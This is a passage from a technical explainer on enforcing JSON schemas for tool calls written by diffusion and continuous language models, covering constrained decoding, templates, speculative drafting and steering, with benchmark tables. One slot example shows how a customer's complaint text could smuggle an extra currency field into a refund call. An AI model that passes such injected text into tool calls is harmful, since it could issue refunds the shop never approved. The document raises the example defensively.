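Dang and Ermon also fixed the field order, yet their scores rose. A rough yardstick helps to compare the two studies. Suppose that a constraint made every call valid and that the repaired calls were correct as often as those that were valid anyway. The expected accuracy would then be the unconstrained accuracy divided by the validity rate. Here it is for greedy JSON calls in Dang and Ermon's test and for the fixed-order prompt in Cao and colleagues':

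| Model | Valid, no constraint | Correct, no constraint | Yardstick | Correct, joint with fixed order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dream-7B | 86.7% | 63.9% | 73.7% | 71.5% |
| LLaDA-8B | 89.5% | 59.6% | 66.6% | 65.6% |
| LLaDA2.2 | 94.9% | 80.8% | 85.2% | 72.7% |
| DiffusionGemma | 89.5% | 76.4% | 85.4% | 37.3% |

The two older models come within about two points of the yardstick, so the fixed order can't have lowered their scores much, most plausibly because they usually copied the field order from the function description in the prompt. In that case, the constraint mainly repaired malformed calls, which they produced often, especially with random sampling or Python-style output.

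DiffusionGemma probably kept using a different order even when the prompt asked for the schema's order. If it had followed the prompt, the restriction would have excluded few of the calls it was most likely to make and couldn't have lowered its accuracy so much. Counting how often its unconstrained calls departed from the schema's order would test this explanation.

The size of DiffusionGemma's canvas may have made the damage worse. The model predicts 256 positions together, and each prediction assumes a certain layout. If the predicted layout puts the currency first but the automaton requires the order number there, the decoder has to fill the number's positions using probabilities predicted for a currency. The decoder also can't add an optional field once the call has passed that field's place in the fixed order, even if the customer supplied the value. Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B fixed only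 two tokens per step in Dang and Ermon's test, compared with about eight for DiffusionGemma, which gave them more chances to adapt to the required layout.

Any test of a constrained decoder should therefore cover field order. If the application needs a fixed order, it should at least use the order the model normally uses in its calls. Otherwise, the decoder should allow any order.

### Support in Mercury 2, vLLM and SGLang

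Cao and colleagues ran their tests on production serving software, with LLaDA2.2 in SGLang and DiffusionGemma in vLLM. They added DConstrain to both servers themselves, so a standard installation of either may not include joint inference. Both servers include XGrammar-2, but it masks one next token at a time, while DiffusionGemma needs custom sampling at every denoising step. A schema option that works for an autoregressive model may therefore not have the same effect on a diffusion model.

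In its Mercury 2 announcement, Inception Labs doesn't explain how the service produces "schema-aligned JSON output" or what happens when a schema uses an unsupported rule, so the phrase alone doesn't establish that the service bounds what reaches the tool.

Developers can look for counterexamples. One test is to offer the refund tool with only `USD` and `EUR` as currencies, describe a customer who clearly paid in pounds, and send the request many times at a high sampling temperature. If any finished call contains `GBP`, the service doesn't enforce the schema. Developers should repeat the test for every schema feature the application relies on, and with optional fields placed before required ones. Passing these tests wouldn't guarantee that every call follows the schema, so the application should keep its own validator.

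## Templates and autoregressive models that write the final call

With joint inference, the diffusion model writes the whole call and extra software keeps it valid. Developers can instead have ordinary code write the braces and field names, leaving only the values to the diffusion model, or have an autoregressive model write the call under a grammar mask after the diffusion model has written the reasoning.

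### Filling in a template

A masked diffusion model can start from text that already has some tokens in place. Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Potential of Diffusion Large Language Model in Controllable Generation*, use this to write JSON. Before the first denoising step, their code puts the braces, field names and punctuation into the output, and the model fills the slots in between. For the refund call, the starting draft might be:

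```
{"order_id": ▢ ▢ ,"currency":" ▢ ","reason":" ▢ ▢ ▢ ▢ "}
```

The code has to estimate how many blanks each value needs. If a slot is too long, the model tends to fill the extra blanks, inventing text if necessary. The improved version of the method, Self-adaptive Schema Scaffolding (S3), therefore prompts the model to write `null` where information is missing, and the model also fills surplus blanks with `null`. This requires no training.

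Xiong and colleagues had LLaDA-1.5 extract seven facts, such as birth date and occupation, from short biographies. They compared S3 with a prompt that contained the full schema. In the table, F1 combines precision and recall for the extracted values, and "invented" is the share of fields with information the biography doesn't support.

| Steps | Matches schema: prompt | Matches schema: S3 | F1: prompt | F1: S3 | Invented: prompt | Invented: S3 |
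|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31.2% | 99.4% | 6.8% | 13.0% | 40.4% | 34.0% |
| 16 | 57.6% | 99.7% | 8.6% | 12.8% | 40.3% | 33.1% |
| 32 | 79.2% | 99.7% | 8.0% | 12.5% | 40.9% | 33.1% |

Putting the template in the output almost eliminated format errors, even with only eight steps, but a third of the fields were still invented, and more steps hardly helped. Putting the template in the prompt instead raised schema validity at eight steps to only 43.1%.

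The paper has a theorem that the expected error falls at least in proportion to the share of tokens the template supplies. But the total error can fall simply because the model has fewer tokens to fill in, even if the values it writes are no more accurate. With a plain template that lacked the `null` instruction, the share of invented fields rose to about 46%.

### What a slot can still break

The refund template ensures that all three fields are present and have the right names. Since code wrote everything outside the slots, the 0.3% to 0.6% of S3's outputs that still broke their schema must have failed inside them. These are some ways a slot in the refund call can go wrong:

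| Slot | What the model writes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `reason` | `Box marked "fragile"` | the stray quotation mark ends the string early, so the call doesn't parse |
| `order_id` | `"48213"` | sound JSON, but a string where the schema requires an integer |
| `currency` | `GBP` | sound JSON, but not an allowed currency |
| `order_id`, with room for three digits | `482` | a valid refund for the wrong order |
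| `reason` | `Broken","currency":"USD` | sound JSON with two currency fields |

In the last row, the slot's contents add a field that isn't in the template. A customer could cause this by putting the same characters in a complaint that the model then copies.

The code should therefore treat each slot as a value instead of pasting its text into the JSON. It can read the order number as an integer, compare the currency with the permitted list, and pass the reason through a JSON serialiser, which escapes quotation marks. It should also strip the `null` padding and reject a slot with nothing else in it, since the refund tool accepts no nulls. If the code sends no call when any value fails these checks, the template bounds what reaches the tool. A shortened order number would still pass, so the slot needs more blanks than the longest legitimate number, and the code should reject a number that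 fills them all.

A template also makes parallel generation easier to control. Separate masks for each position fail when the token at one position limits what another can hold, but the refund tool's schema has no rules linking one field's value to another's. If `USD` and `EUR` are single tokens, a mask on the `currency` slot is enough to exclude every other currency, even when the model fills every slot in the same pass. Slots with several tokens need more care because, for example, a JSON number can't start with a zero directly followed by another digit.

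The main limitation is that the code needs the tool, the number of calls and the choice of optional fields before it can build the template. Xiong and colleagues' test always used the same seven fields. An agent with a hundred tools would need an earlier step to choose one, and a mistake there would produce a well-formed call to the wrong tool. A template also fixes the field order, which halved DiffusionGemma's accuracy in Cao and colleagues' test. The loss might be smaller with a template because the field names are in the model's input from the first pass, but nobody seems to have tested this. If the model can overwrite tokens, the sampler must also keep the template's tokens unchanged at every step.

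### Pre-filled boundaries in DLLM-Searcher

*DLLM-Searcher* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) supplies only the markers that open and close a tool call. Its search agent puts them near the end of a 128-token block and leaves the space before them for reasoning. The sampler then adds 0.5 to the confidence score of every position between the markers. Because it fills the most confident positions first, it completes the call before the reasoning nearly 100% of the time. The application can start the search while the model is still writing its reasoning, which shortened the total time by 13% to 22% on four sets of questions.

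Autoregressive models can also write the call first, but three Qwen3 models lost noticeable accuracy when told to do so. DLLM-Searcher gained accuracy on two of the four sets and lost a little on the others. Zhao, Xu and colleagues suggest that each pass already uses information about reasoning the model has not yet written.

The markers show where the call belongs but don't ensure that the JSON between them is valid. SDAR, the underlying diffusion model, failed on all 500 test questions before the team trained it for search. It wrote nothing in 31% of cases, reasoned but made no call in 28%, wrote malformed markers around its reasoning in 18%, and wrote a malformed call in 7%. Pre-filled markers could prevent some of the missing calls. For correct JSON, the team relied on training, first on 3,977 well-formed examples and then on pairs of successful and unsuccessful searches. The paper doesn't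 report how many calls were valid afterwards.

That training doesn't transfer well to other tools. In *Metacognitive Decoding*, Zhao and colleagues, a different group, tested DLLM-Searcher on BFCL and measured 40.9% accuracy on live cases and 16.1% on the others. A LLaDA-8B model they fine-tuned on tool use scored 66.5% and 63.6%.

Running the call before the model writes its reasoning also suits some tools better than others. An unnecessary search does little harm, but a refund would leave the shop's account before the model had written why the customer should get it.

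### Switching modes for the call

A model that supports both diffusion and autoregressive decoding could reason with diffusion and write the tool call one token at a time. The server would run diffusion until a finished block contained the marker that opens a tool call. It would then discard everything after the marker, switch to autoregressive decoding and apply the tool's grammar mask until the call was complete. Within the call, this is ordinary constrained decoding, with the same bound and weaknesses.

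The bound also depends on the switch between modes. If the diffusion mode misspells the opening marker, the grammar never takes effect, and a lenient parser might still extract a call from the text that follows. The parser should therefore accept only calls that the autoregressive mode wrote under the grammar mask.

DiffusionGemma could be used this way, because its weights still work in the original Gemma 4 architecture. It also re-encodes each finished canvas with attention only to earlier text, as an autoregressive model does, so the stored results should be usable in both modes. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* gives these scores on Tau2-bench, with reasoning switched on:

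| | DiffusionGemma, diffusion | DiffusionGemma, autoregressive | Gemma 4 with multi-token prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 71.5 | 75.4 | 85.5 |
| Airline | 69.0 | 72.0 | 76.0 |
| Telecom | 28.1 | 33.8 | 43.0 |
| Tokens per second | 1,479 | 204 | 303 |

The autoregressive mode recovers between a quarter and a little over two fifths of the gap to Gemma 4. In this test it wrote the entire response, including the reasoning, so the scores don't show how much an agent would gain by switching to it only for the call. The report suggests hybrid decoding but doesn't test it.

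*Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion* (2026) describes models with 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters, trained jointly on autoregressive and diffusion objectives so that they can switch between modes. Each can generate autoregressively, by diffusion, or by drafting with diffusion and checking the draft autoregressively. Some models that generate continuous vectors also leave the final text to an autoregressive decoder, and a server could apply the same mask to that decoder.

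### Drafting with diffusion and accepting under a mask

When the server switches modes, it discards the diffusion mode's predictions for the call. Those predictions can instead serve as a draft. Sahoo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Lossless Speedups in LLMs via Discrete Diffusion*, do this for all text with their model Uno, released in September. Uno is an autoregressive model with frozen weights and a small set of diffusion weights added to every layer. In one pass, it drafts a block of perhaps four or sixteen tokens. In a second pass, the autoregressive weights alone predict the token at each position, given the drafted tokens before it.

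Let $q_i(v)$ be the probability with which the diffusion weights drafted token $v$ at position $i$, and $p_i(v)$ the probability that the autoregressive weights give it. Going from left to right, the sampler accepts the token with probability

$$\min\left(1,\frac{p_i(v)}{q_i(v)}\right).$$

At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement $u$ with probability

$$\frac{\max(0,\,p_i(u)-q_i(u))}{\sum_w\max(0,\,p_i(w)-q_i(w))}.$$

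The denominator equals the total probability of a rejection. A token therefore appears with probability $\min(p_i,q_i)$ as an accepted draft and $\max(0,p_i-q_i)$ as a replacement, and these probabilities add up to $p_i$. The output has exactly the distribution of the autoregressive model, and a poor draft only slows generation.

This means that a grammar mask works only if the server applies it to $p$, the accepting distribution. Take the earlier refund example, with `GBP` at 0.5, `EUR` at 0.3, `USD` at 0.1 and everything else at 0.1. If the server masks only the draft, the diffusion weights might propose `EUR` with probability 0.75 and `USD` with 0.25. The sampler accepts each of them 40% of the time. In the other 60% of cases, it draws a replacement from what is left of $p$, which is five parts `GBP` to one part everything else. The final probabilities are:

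| Where the mask applies | `GBP` | `EUR` | `USD` | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 50% | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| Draft only | 50% | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| Accepting distribution | 0% | 75% | 25% | 0% |

Masking only the draft has no effect on the output. When the mask applies to $p$, a forbidden token has an acceptance probability of zero and can't be drawn as a replacement either. Masking the draft as well is optional, but it should save time because fewer drafted tokens will be rejected.

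In Uno, the mask has to cover two more tokens. The first is the opening token of each block, which the autoregressive weights write directly and the sampler keeps without a check. The second is a token the sampler adds from $p$ if it accepts the whole draft. The grammar engine can compute all the masks by following the draft from left to right, but if Uno checks several alternative drafts at once, each draft needs its own grammar state.

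Sahoo and colleagues also found a fault in the published sampler for I-DLM, an earlier model that drafts and verifies. The sampler always drafted the most likely token, but its acceptance rule still used the probabilities for random drafting. It therefore accepted some tokens too often, and accuracy on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, fell from 70.7% to 63.0%. With a grammar mask, this fault would distort the choice among valid calls but not let an invalid one through, because the ratio for a forbidden token is zero whatever the value of $q$. However, Uno's algorithm rejects a token only when a random number exceeds the ratio, so a forbidden token could pass if the generator returns exactly zero. The code should therefore reject any token whose ratio is zero without drawing a random number.

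Uno can also run without verification. Sahoo and colleagues suggest turning verification off if additional denoising steps ever produce better text than the autoregressive weights. Doing so inside a tool call would remove the bound on what reaches the tool, because the mask works through the distribution that verification uses to accept tokens.

### Uno against DiffusionGemma and Mercury 2

Sahoo and colleagues compared an 8-billion-parameter Uno with three diffusion models. Terminal-Bench tests agents on command-line tasks, and τ³ Banking, a newer benchmark in the Tau-bench family, tests them on customer service. Dashes mark results that the paper doesn't give.

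| | Uno | Mercury 2 | DiffusionGemma | Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ³ Banking | 25.8 | 9 | – | – |
| Tau2-bench, telecom | 90.1 | 71 | 68.1 | 14.3 |
| Tau2-bench, retail | 67.1 | – | 65.5 | 5.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 39.6 | 27 | 14.7 | 4.5 |
| Tokens per second, one request | 405 | 769 | 836 | 290 |
| Tokens per second, many requests | 5,255 | 1,197 | 1,136 | 2,794 |

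Uno has the highest score in every row, but some of the differences are uncertain. Google DeepMind's report gives DiffusionGemma 71.5 on retail, which is above Uno's score, and 28.1 on telecom, which is 40 points below the figure here. The two teams must have run the benchmark differently. Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion was limited to 8,192 tokens per output, which may have hurt it on long tasks. Uno and DiffusionGemma could write up to 131,072.

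The scores also don't isolate the effect of drafting and verifying. Uno's autoregressive weights were trained on about 23 trillion tokens and with reinforcement learning that included tool use, and verification only preserves the resulting quality. None of the figures measures schema validity, and there seem to be no published tests of Uno with a grammar mask.

For a single request, Uno is a little over twice as fast as its autoregressive base but only half as fast as DiffusionGemma. Uno overtakes DiffusionGemma when a server handles many requests, and it is still about 1.5 times as fast as its base with 64 at once. The comparison with Mercury 2 under load is weaker because the outside measurement that Sahoo and colleagues cite used only ten simultaneous requests, so it doesn't measure the service's full capacity.

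Tool use seems to benefit less from Uno than other work does. With the settings for a single request, Uno averaged 2.7 tokens per pass over all benchmarks, but 2.1 on the telecom tasks. A strict schema could further reduce the tokens per pass if the diffusion weights often draft tokens that the grammar forbids.

### A separate model that edits the call

A system can also have another model correct the diffusion model's finished call. Lu and colleagues tested such editors in *The Bitter Lesson of Diffusion Language Models for Agentic Workflows*, but mostly with an autoregressive model, Qwen3-8B or Ministral-8B, running the agent instead of a diffusion model. A selector model shortlisted relevant tools beforehand, and an editor rewrote malformed calls afterwards without changing the function or its arguments. They tried both autoregressive and diffusion models as selector and editor on 200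 multi-turn BFCL cases.

Autoregressive models did better both at selecting tools and at editing calls. LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B came close to them, even as editors, while Fast-dLLM v2 and dLLM-Var made results worse as editors. As a selector, dLLM-Var helped Qwen3-8B but harmed Ministral-8B. Lu and colleagues think this is because it removed too few tools from the list, and only the stronger model could handle what remained. They conclude that diffusion models are good selectors but poor editors, but this fits only two of the four they tested.

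An unconstrained editor, autoregressive or not, doesn't limit what reaches the tool. It writes new text, so it can drop a comma or add a field that the first model never wrote. If the editor writes under a grammar mask, its completed calls match the schema, but their meaning may change. For example, if the first model wrote `GBP` and the schema doesn't allow it, the masked editor can't copy the value and may write `EUR` instead. The application should compare the values before and after the edit and reject the call if any of them changed.

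### What autoregressive finishing costs

An illustrative calculation shows how much time these designs take. Suppose an agent writes 600 tokens of reasoning and a 60-token call, and that the model writes 1,500 tokens per second by diffusion and 150 autoregressively. If it switches modes for the call, the total is

$$\frac{600}{1500}+\frac{60}{150}=0.4+0.4=0.8\text{ seconds.}$$

The call makes up only a tenth of the text but takes half the time. If diffusion writes both parts, the total is $660/1500$, or 0.44 seconds. The table adds some variations, without counting the time needed to read the prompt or switch modes:

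| Who writes the 60-token call | Total time |
|---|---|
| Diffusion | 0.44 s |
| Diffusion, with an autoregressive rewrite for the 10% of calls that fail validation | 0.48 s |
| Code supplies 40 tokens from a template, autoregressive mode writes 20 | 0.53 s |
| Diffusion drafts and autoregressive weights verify, at 2.2 times autoregressive speed | 0.58 s |
| Autoregressive mode | 0.80 s |
| Autoregressive mode, which also writes the reasoning | 4.40 s |

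Diffusion doesn't reach its full speed on short calls. At about eight tokens per pass, as in Cao and colleagues' test, DiffusionGemma would need eight passes for this call, or 0.11 seconds instead of 0.04. Even so, it could make three complete attempts in the 0.4 seconds the autoregressive call takes, and three are usually enough to get a valid call. Better formatting alone is therefore a weak reason to write every call autoregressively when the schema is simple.

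Rewriting the call in autoregressive mode after it fails validation is more attractive, because it adds little to the average time and helps with requests on which the diffusion model would repeat the same format error at every retry. The autoregressive mode should write the new call from the customer's request and the reasoning, without the invalid call in its context.

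## Models that generate continuous vectors

The diffusion models discussed so far hold tokens at every stage, even if some of those tokens are blank or random. A continuous model starts with noise and refines it into vectors, which are lists of real numbers. Each vector represents one position or a longer passage. A grammar engine has no text to check until the model converts these vectors into tokens.

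Hu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *ELF*, describe a small model that uses 768 numbers per token. In training, an encoder turns real text into clean vectors $x$, and the training code mixes them with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$z_t=t\,x+(1-t)\,\epsilon.$$

$z_t$ is pure noise at $t=0$ and the clean vectors $x$ at $t=1$. The network learns to predict $x$ from $z_t$. To generate text, the sampler starts from noise and repeatedly moves every vector part of the way towards the network's prediction. At the end, the network runs once more in a decoding mode and scores every token in the vocabulary at each position. ELF then takes the highest-scoring token at each position.

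In the refund call, the vector at the currency's position might start as noise, move towards a region shared by several currencies, and end up closest to `EUR`. Each pass takes all the vectors in the call as input and updates them together.

### Why interest returned in 2026

Continuous models were popular in 2022, but after 2023 almost all new research on diffusion language models used discrete tokens, according to Dieleman's *Continuous diffusion language models* (2026). Dieleman, a Google DeepMind researcher who worked on some of the early continuous models, suggests that one reason was a 2023 measurement showing that training PLAID was 64 times less efficient than training an autoregressive model.

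Dieleman thinks continuous models have come back mainly because they are easier to distil, or train to produce in a few passes what used to take many. A discrete model that fills all positions in one pass can't coordinate a closing quotation mark with the brace after it. A continuous model gets its randomness from the noise it starts with, and can turn each noise sample into a different complete text. In the earlier example with three possible endings, 40% of noise samples could lead to `"` followed by `}`, and the rest to the two endings with punctuation. The choice between endings would then be settled before the vectors become tokens.

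In practice, a network may not learn this perfectly. *Large Language Continuous Diffusion Models* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents NVIDIA's Nemotron-Labs-Sigma, which has versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters. Earlier continuous models had fewer than 2 billion. Sigma refines text in blocks of 32 tokens. With eight passes per block, its distilled version roughly matches the original's results with 256 passes on GSM8K and on HumanEval, a coding benchmark. On MBPP, another coding benchmark, the distilled 3-billion-parameter model stayed within 3% of the original's accuracy, but using few passes introduced syntax errors. It would probably introduce them in JSON too. The main results cover mathematics, coding, knowledge and instruction following, but not tool calls.

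Other models from 2026 are research prototypes. *Flow Map Language Models* (2026) and *LangFlow* (2026) both report better text quality than discrete diffusion models, though with somewhat less varied output in some tests. Dieleman warns that such comparisons can mislead, because it is easy to make a diffusion sampler's output seem better by making it less varied.

### When token probabilities become available

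Some continuous models predict token probabilities in every pass. Sigma, PLAID and LangFlow work this way. Sigma gives each token $v$ a fixed vector $E_v$, and its prediction for position $i$ is the average of these vectors, weighted by the predicted probabilities:

$$\hat e_i=\sum_v p_i(v)\,E_v.$$

If the model gives `GBP` a probability of 0.5, `EUR` 0.3 and `USD` 0.1, the predicted vector lies between the three, closest to `GBP`. A schema can influence generation from the first pass, because these probabilities show how likely the current prediction is to give a valid call.

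ELF doesn't predict tokens until the last step. Its vectors also depend on context, so `EUR` has no fixed vector. A server could run ELF's decoding mode before then, but that mode is trained on nearly finished vectors, so its scores for half-formed ones may be unreliable.

In other designs, a separate autoregressive decoder generates the text from the finished vectors. Some models also compress several tokens into one vector; CALM, for example, uses one vector for every four tokens (Du and Ma, 2026, *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion*). A schema can't apply directly to one of CALM's vectors, since the vector might cover the end of the order number, a comma and part of the next field name.

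| Design | Example | Token probabilities | Where a schema can attach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities throughout | Sigma, PLAID | in every pass | every pass, final conversion, finished text |
| Vectors until the end | ELF | in the last pass | final conversion, finished text |
| Separate autoregressive decoder | CoDAR | as the decoder writes | each token the decoder writes, finished text |

### Steering the vectors with gradients

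A continuous model's vectors can change by small amounts, so software can calculate which small change would make a desired property more likely. In Li, Thickstun and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion-LM Improves Controllable Text Generation*, a separate classifier estimates the probability that the vectors $x_{t-1}$ will give text with a property $c$. After each denoising step, the sampler moves the vectors in the direction of

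$$\nabla\log p(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)+\nabla\log p(c\mid x_{t-1}).$$

The first term keeps the text plausible, and the second pushes it towards the property. This method scored between 81% and 94% on four tasks, such as mentioning a given fact about a restaurant or following a given sentence structure.

The currency field shows why steering doesn't exclude anything. Suppose that software adjusts the token scores directly, to keep the arithmetic simple, and let $S$ be the total probability of the valid currencies. The gradient of $\log S$ is $p_v(1-S)/S$ for the score of a valid token and $-p_v$ for an invalid one. With the earlier probabilities, and all remaining tokens treated as one, a step of size 1 has this effect:

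| | `GBP` | `EUR` | `USD` | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50% | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| After | 31% | 48% | 12% | 9% |

`EUR` is now the top choice, but `GBP` still has almost a third of the probability. More steps would reduce that share further but never to zero, and the push gets weaker as $S$ approaches 1. If the model had started with `GBP` at 99%, `EUR` at 0.6% and `USD` at 0.2%, the same step would leave `GBP` at about 96%. A bound has to hold for any scores the network produces, so steering can't provide one.

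### A published test on JSON schemas

Kim, Berg-Kirkpatrick and D'Antoni (2026), in *Continuous Diffusion Models Can Obey Formal Syntax*, tested steering on schemas. Their method, Diffinity, replaces the trained classifier with an exact calculation. Like joint inference, it turns the schema into an automaton and sums over the valid paths. The result is $P_V$, the probability that independent draws from the current token probabilities would give a valid string. Each denoising step then becomes

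$$x_{t-1}=\mu_\theta(x_t,t)+\gamma\sigma_t^2\,\nabla\log P_V(x_t)+\sigma_t\epsilon,$$

where $\mu_\theta$ is the model's ordinary update, $\sigma_t$ is the noise level and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the steering.

They applied it to PLAID, using 70 schemas from JSONSchemaBench and generating ten outputs of 64 tokens each. They left out schemas that an automaton couldn't express or that produced very large automata.

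| Model and method | Valid outputs | Schemas with at least one valid output in ten |
|---|---|---|
| PLAID, Diffinity at strength 1.0 | 30.4% | not given |
| PLAID, Diffinity at strength 2.5 | 68.4% | 91.4% |
| PLAID, trained classifiers | 0% | 0% |
| LLaDA-8B with DINGO | 63.3% | 100% |
| GPT-2 Large with a grammar mask | 77.0% | 98.6% |

The trained classifiers failed even though they could distinguish valid from invalid examples fairly well. Steering raised the best classifier's average score from 0.4 to 0.6, but this increase did not yield valid JSON.

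LLaDA-8B's result is surprising because DINGO chooses complete valid paths. The rule allowed any text before and after the JSON, so a decoder working in blocks may have run out of tokens before finishing the object. Diffinity benefited from the loose rule. Its share of valid outputs fell from 68.4% to 33.6% when the JSON had to come first, with only end-of-text tokens after it. Kim and colleagues attribute the drop to PLAID, which rarely generates end-of-text tokens on its own.

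The paper describes Diffinity as sampling from the model's distribution restricted to valid text. Exact sampling would make every output valid at strength 1.0, but only 30.4% of Diffinity's outputs were valid at that setting. The calculation is exact for independent draws from the current prediction, but that prediction changes in every later pass. Steering still preserved some of the model's preferences. When a rule allowed sentences starting with either "The" or "It", Diffinity's outputs started with "The" less often as the text required after "The" became longer and less likely. With GPT-2 Small and a grammar mask, that frequency hardly changed.

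Diffinity took roughly two to three times as long as unconstrained generation. PLAID received no requests to answer, so the test did not measure whether a steered model would choose the right tool or arguments.

### Forcing the final conversion to be valid

Models that generate one vector per token finish by computing a score for every vocabulary token at every position. *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (2026) notes that ELF computes these scores with a linear output layer. Joint inference needs only these scores and an automaton, so a server could choose all the tokens together from among the valid calls instead of taking the top token at each position. The output would then match the schema whatever the vectors contained, as long as the automaton was correct and the call fit into the available positions.

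Diffinity already has the automaton and the final probabilities, but it takes the most probable token at each position. Choosing the tokens jointly instead should raise its share of valid outputs from 68.4% to 100%. The calculation would run only once per output, or once per block in a model like Sigma, whereas a masked model repeats it in every pass. This is a deduction, because there seem to be no published tests of joint inference on continuous models. Dang and Ermon tested it only on masked models.

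The main objection is that the model forms the vectors without the schema. In a masked model, joint inference fixes a few valid tokens and the next pass adapts the others to them, but here no pass follows the final conversion to tokens. Suppose the customer paid in pounds and the final vectors represent a call with `GBP` as the currency and "Refund in pounds" as the reason. At the currency's position, the final scores give `GBP` 96%, `EUR` 3% and `USD` 1%. If the schema allows only `EUR` and `USD`, joint inference picks `EUR` three times out of four. The call passes the schema, but its currency contradicts its reason, and the shop may refund the wrong amount.

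A missing token can do more damage. If the vectors leave out the opening brace, a valid call in the schema's field order has to shift everything by one position:

```
position            1             2             3                4
vectors favour      "order_id":   48213         ,"currency":"    EUR
schema requires     {             "order_id":   a number         ,"currency":"
```

At position 3, the decoder must choose an order number using scores the model produced for a field name. Every number has a tiny probability there, so the one it chooses has little to do with the customer's order. The decoder thus turns a malformed call, which any validator would have caught, into a valid call that issues a refund for someone else.

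Joint inference calculates $P_V$ before choosing a call, so a low value can serve as a warning in such cases. In the `GBP` example, $P_V$ is at most 4%, and with the missing brace it would be close to zero. The server could send nothing if $P_V$ falls below a set minimum. A long `reason` wouldn't trigger the warning by itself, because nearly any text is valid there. The server could also compare the forced call with the model's most probable tokens, and accept changes to punctuation but not to argument values.

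Text quality depends on which tokens a new decoder changes, as well as how many. Du and Ma replaced ELF's decoder with a simpler one that reads each vector separately, then restored the original decoder's choice at half of the positions where the two disagreed. Restoring the rarest tokens first gave text to which another language model assigned slightly higher probability than text with the same number restored at random. Starting with the tokens where the original decoder's confidence was lowest gave worse text than random restoration.

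The simpler decoder agreed with the original on 97.17% of tokens, but it disagreed most often on numbers and rare words. If disagreements were independent, the two decoders would produce identical output for only about 42% of 30-token calls, and the order number would be especially likely to differ. Joint inference should therefore use scores from the model's own decoder.

ELF's decoder reads all the vectors together, so the server also shouldn't correct one vector and then decode the whole call again. When Du and Ma kept eight vectors in each text unchanged but disturbed the vectors around them, between 1.1% and 2.4% of the tokens at those eight positions changed. Correcting the currency's vector is a much smaller disturbance, but it could still change the order number.

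Models with token probabilities in every pass could take the schema into account before the final conversion. The server could use joint inference's token probabilities, which count only valid calls, in the weighted average that forms the predicted vector. At the currency's position, the prediction would then lie between the vectors for `EUR` and `USD`, and later passes could adjust the reason to match. Diffusion-LM has a cruder version called clamping, which moves each predicted vector to the nearest word's vector during generation. Nobody seems to have tried the schema-based version, which would need the joint calculation in every pass, and early predictions may be too vague to show where each field belongs. The bound on what reaches the tool would still come from the final conversion.

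### An autoregressive decoder that reads the vectors

In Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CoDAR*, a diffusion model first generates all the vectors $\hat x_0$. An autoregressive decoder then writes the text $y$ one token at a time, reading both the vectors and the tokens it has already written:

$$p(y\mid\hat x_0)=\prod_{i=1}^{L}p(y_i\mid y_1,\dots,y_{i-1},\hat x_0).$$

An ordinary grammar mask can constrain each of these draws, with the same bound and weaknesses as in any autoregressive model. If the mask replaces `GBP` with `EUR`, the decoder can adapt the rest of the call, which it couldn't do if it chose all the tokens at once. But it can't change what it has already written, and the vectors it reads still indicate pounds.

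CoDAR includes the decoder because converting each vector separately lost too much information. In the paper's test, a linear layer recovered the right token 15% to 30% of the time, depending on the size of the vectors, while the autoregressive decoder recovered 84% to 92%. Du and Ma's much higher figure for a simple decoder is consistent with this, because they measured agreement with ELF's own choices on vectors that already carried information about their context.

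Even at 92% accuracy, about one token in twelve is wrong. The decoder can infer a missing comma from the surrounding text, but if the vectors don't preserve the order number exactly, it may write a different, equally plausible number that the grammar mask would accept. Shen and colleagues tested CoDAR on general text, without tool calls or a grammar. The decoder also writes one token at a time, which gives up some of the speed that makes diffusion attractive.

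Sigma keeps more of that speed because the same network also has an autoregressive mode, so it can draft and verify its own text, much as Uno does. It drafts 32 tokens in one pass from noise, and the autoregressive mode accepts only those that match its top choices. With one request at a time, the 8-billion-parameter model wrote on average 3.46 times as fast this way as in autoregressive mode alone. As with Uno, the server would have to apply the grammar mask to the autoregressive choices as well as the draft. Yang and colleagues don't report testing this method with a grammar, but it needs fewer new parts than any other way of enforcing a schema inside a continuous model.

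Using autoregressive mode may reduce accuracy somewhat. Across six mathematics and coding benchmarks, the 8-billion-parameter base model averaged 67.5 in autoregressive mode, 70.2 in diffusion mode with 32 steps per block, and 71.2 in diffusion mode with 256 steps per block.

### Validating the finished text

A validator and retry loop also work with these models because they need only the finished text. As with DiffusionGemma, each try starts from new noise unless the server reuses the random seed, so the output can differ between tries even if the sampler is otherwise deterministic.

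Drawing new noise for each try doesn't make the tries independent. With Diffinity at strength 2.5, 68.4% of outputs were valid, but 6 of the 70 schemas had no valid output in ten tries, which would almost never happen if each try independently had a 68.4% chance of success. A gate would have sent nothing to the tool for those six schemas.

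## What a schema-valid call can still get wrong

A gate that validates every finished call works with all the models described so far, but it compares the call only with the schema. The call can still be the wrong thing to do. Suppose the shop's agent also has the tools `send_replacement` and `cancel_order`. All four of these refunds pass validation:

| Failure | What the customer writes | What the agent sends |
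|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | "Order 48213 arrived broken. Please send a new one." | a refund for order 48213 |
| Wrong value | "Order 48213 arrived broken. I'd like my money back." | a refund for order 48218 |
| No call wanted | "How long do refunds usually take?" | a refund for the customer's latest order |
| Request unfulfilled | "Please refund order 48213 and cancel order 48390." | a refund for order 48213 and nothing else |

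Benchmark scores can miss some of these errors. According to *LoopTool* (2025), BFCL's relevance score counts a call if it suits the request, even when its values are wrong. *Agent-Reflex* (2026) notes that a model can score almost perfectly on BFCL's simpler single calls and still fail tasks that take several turns.

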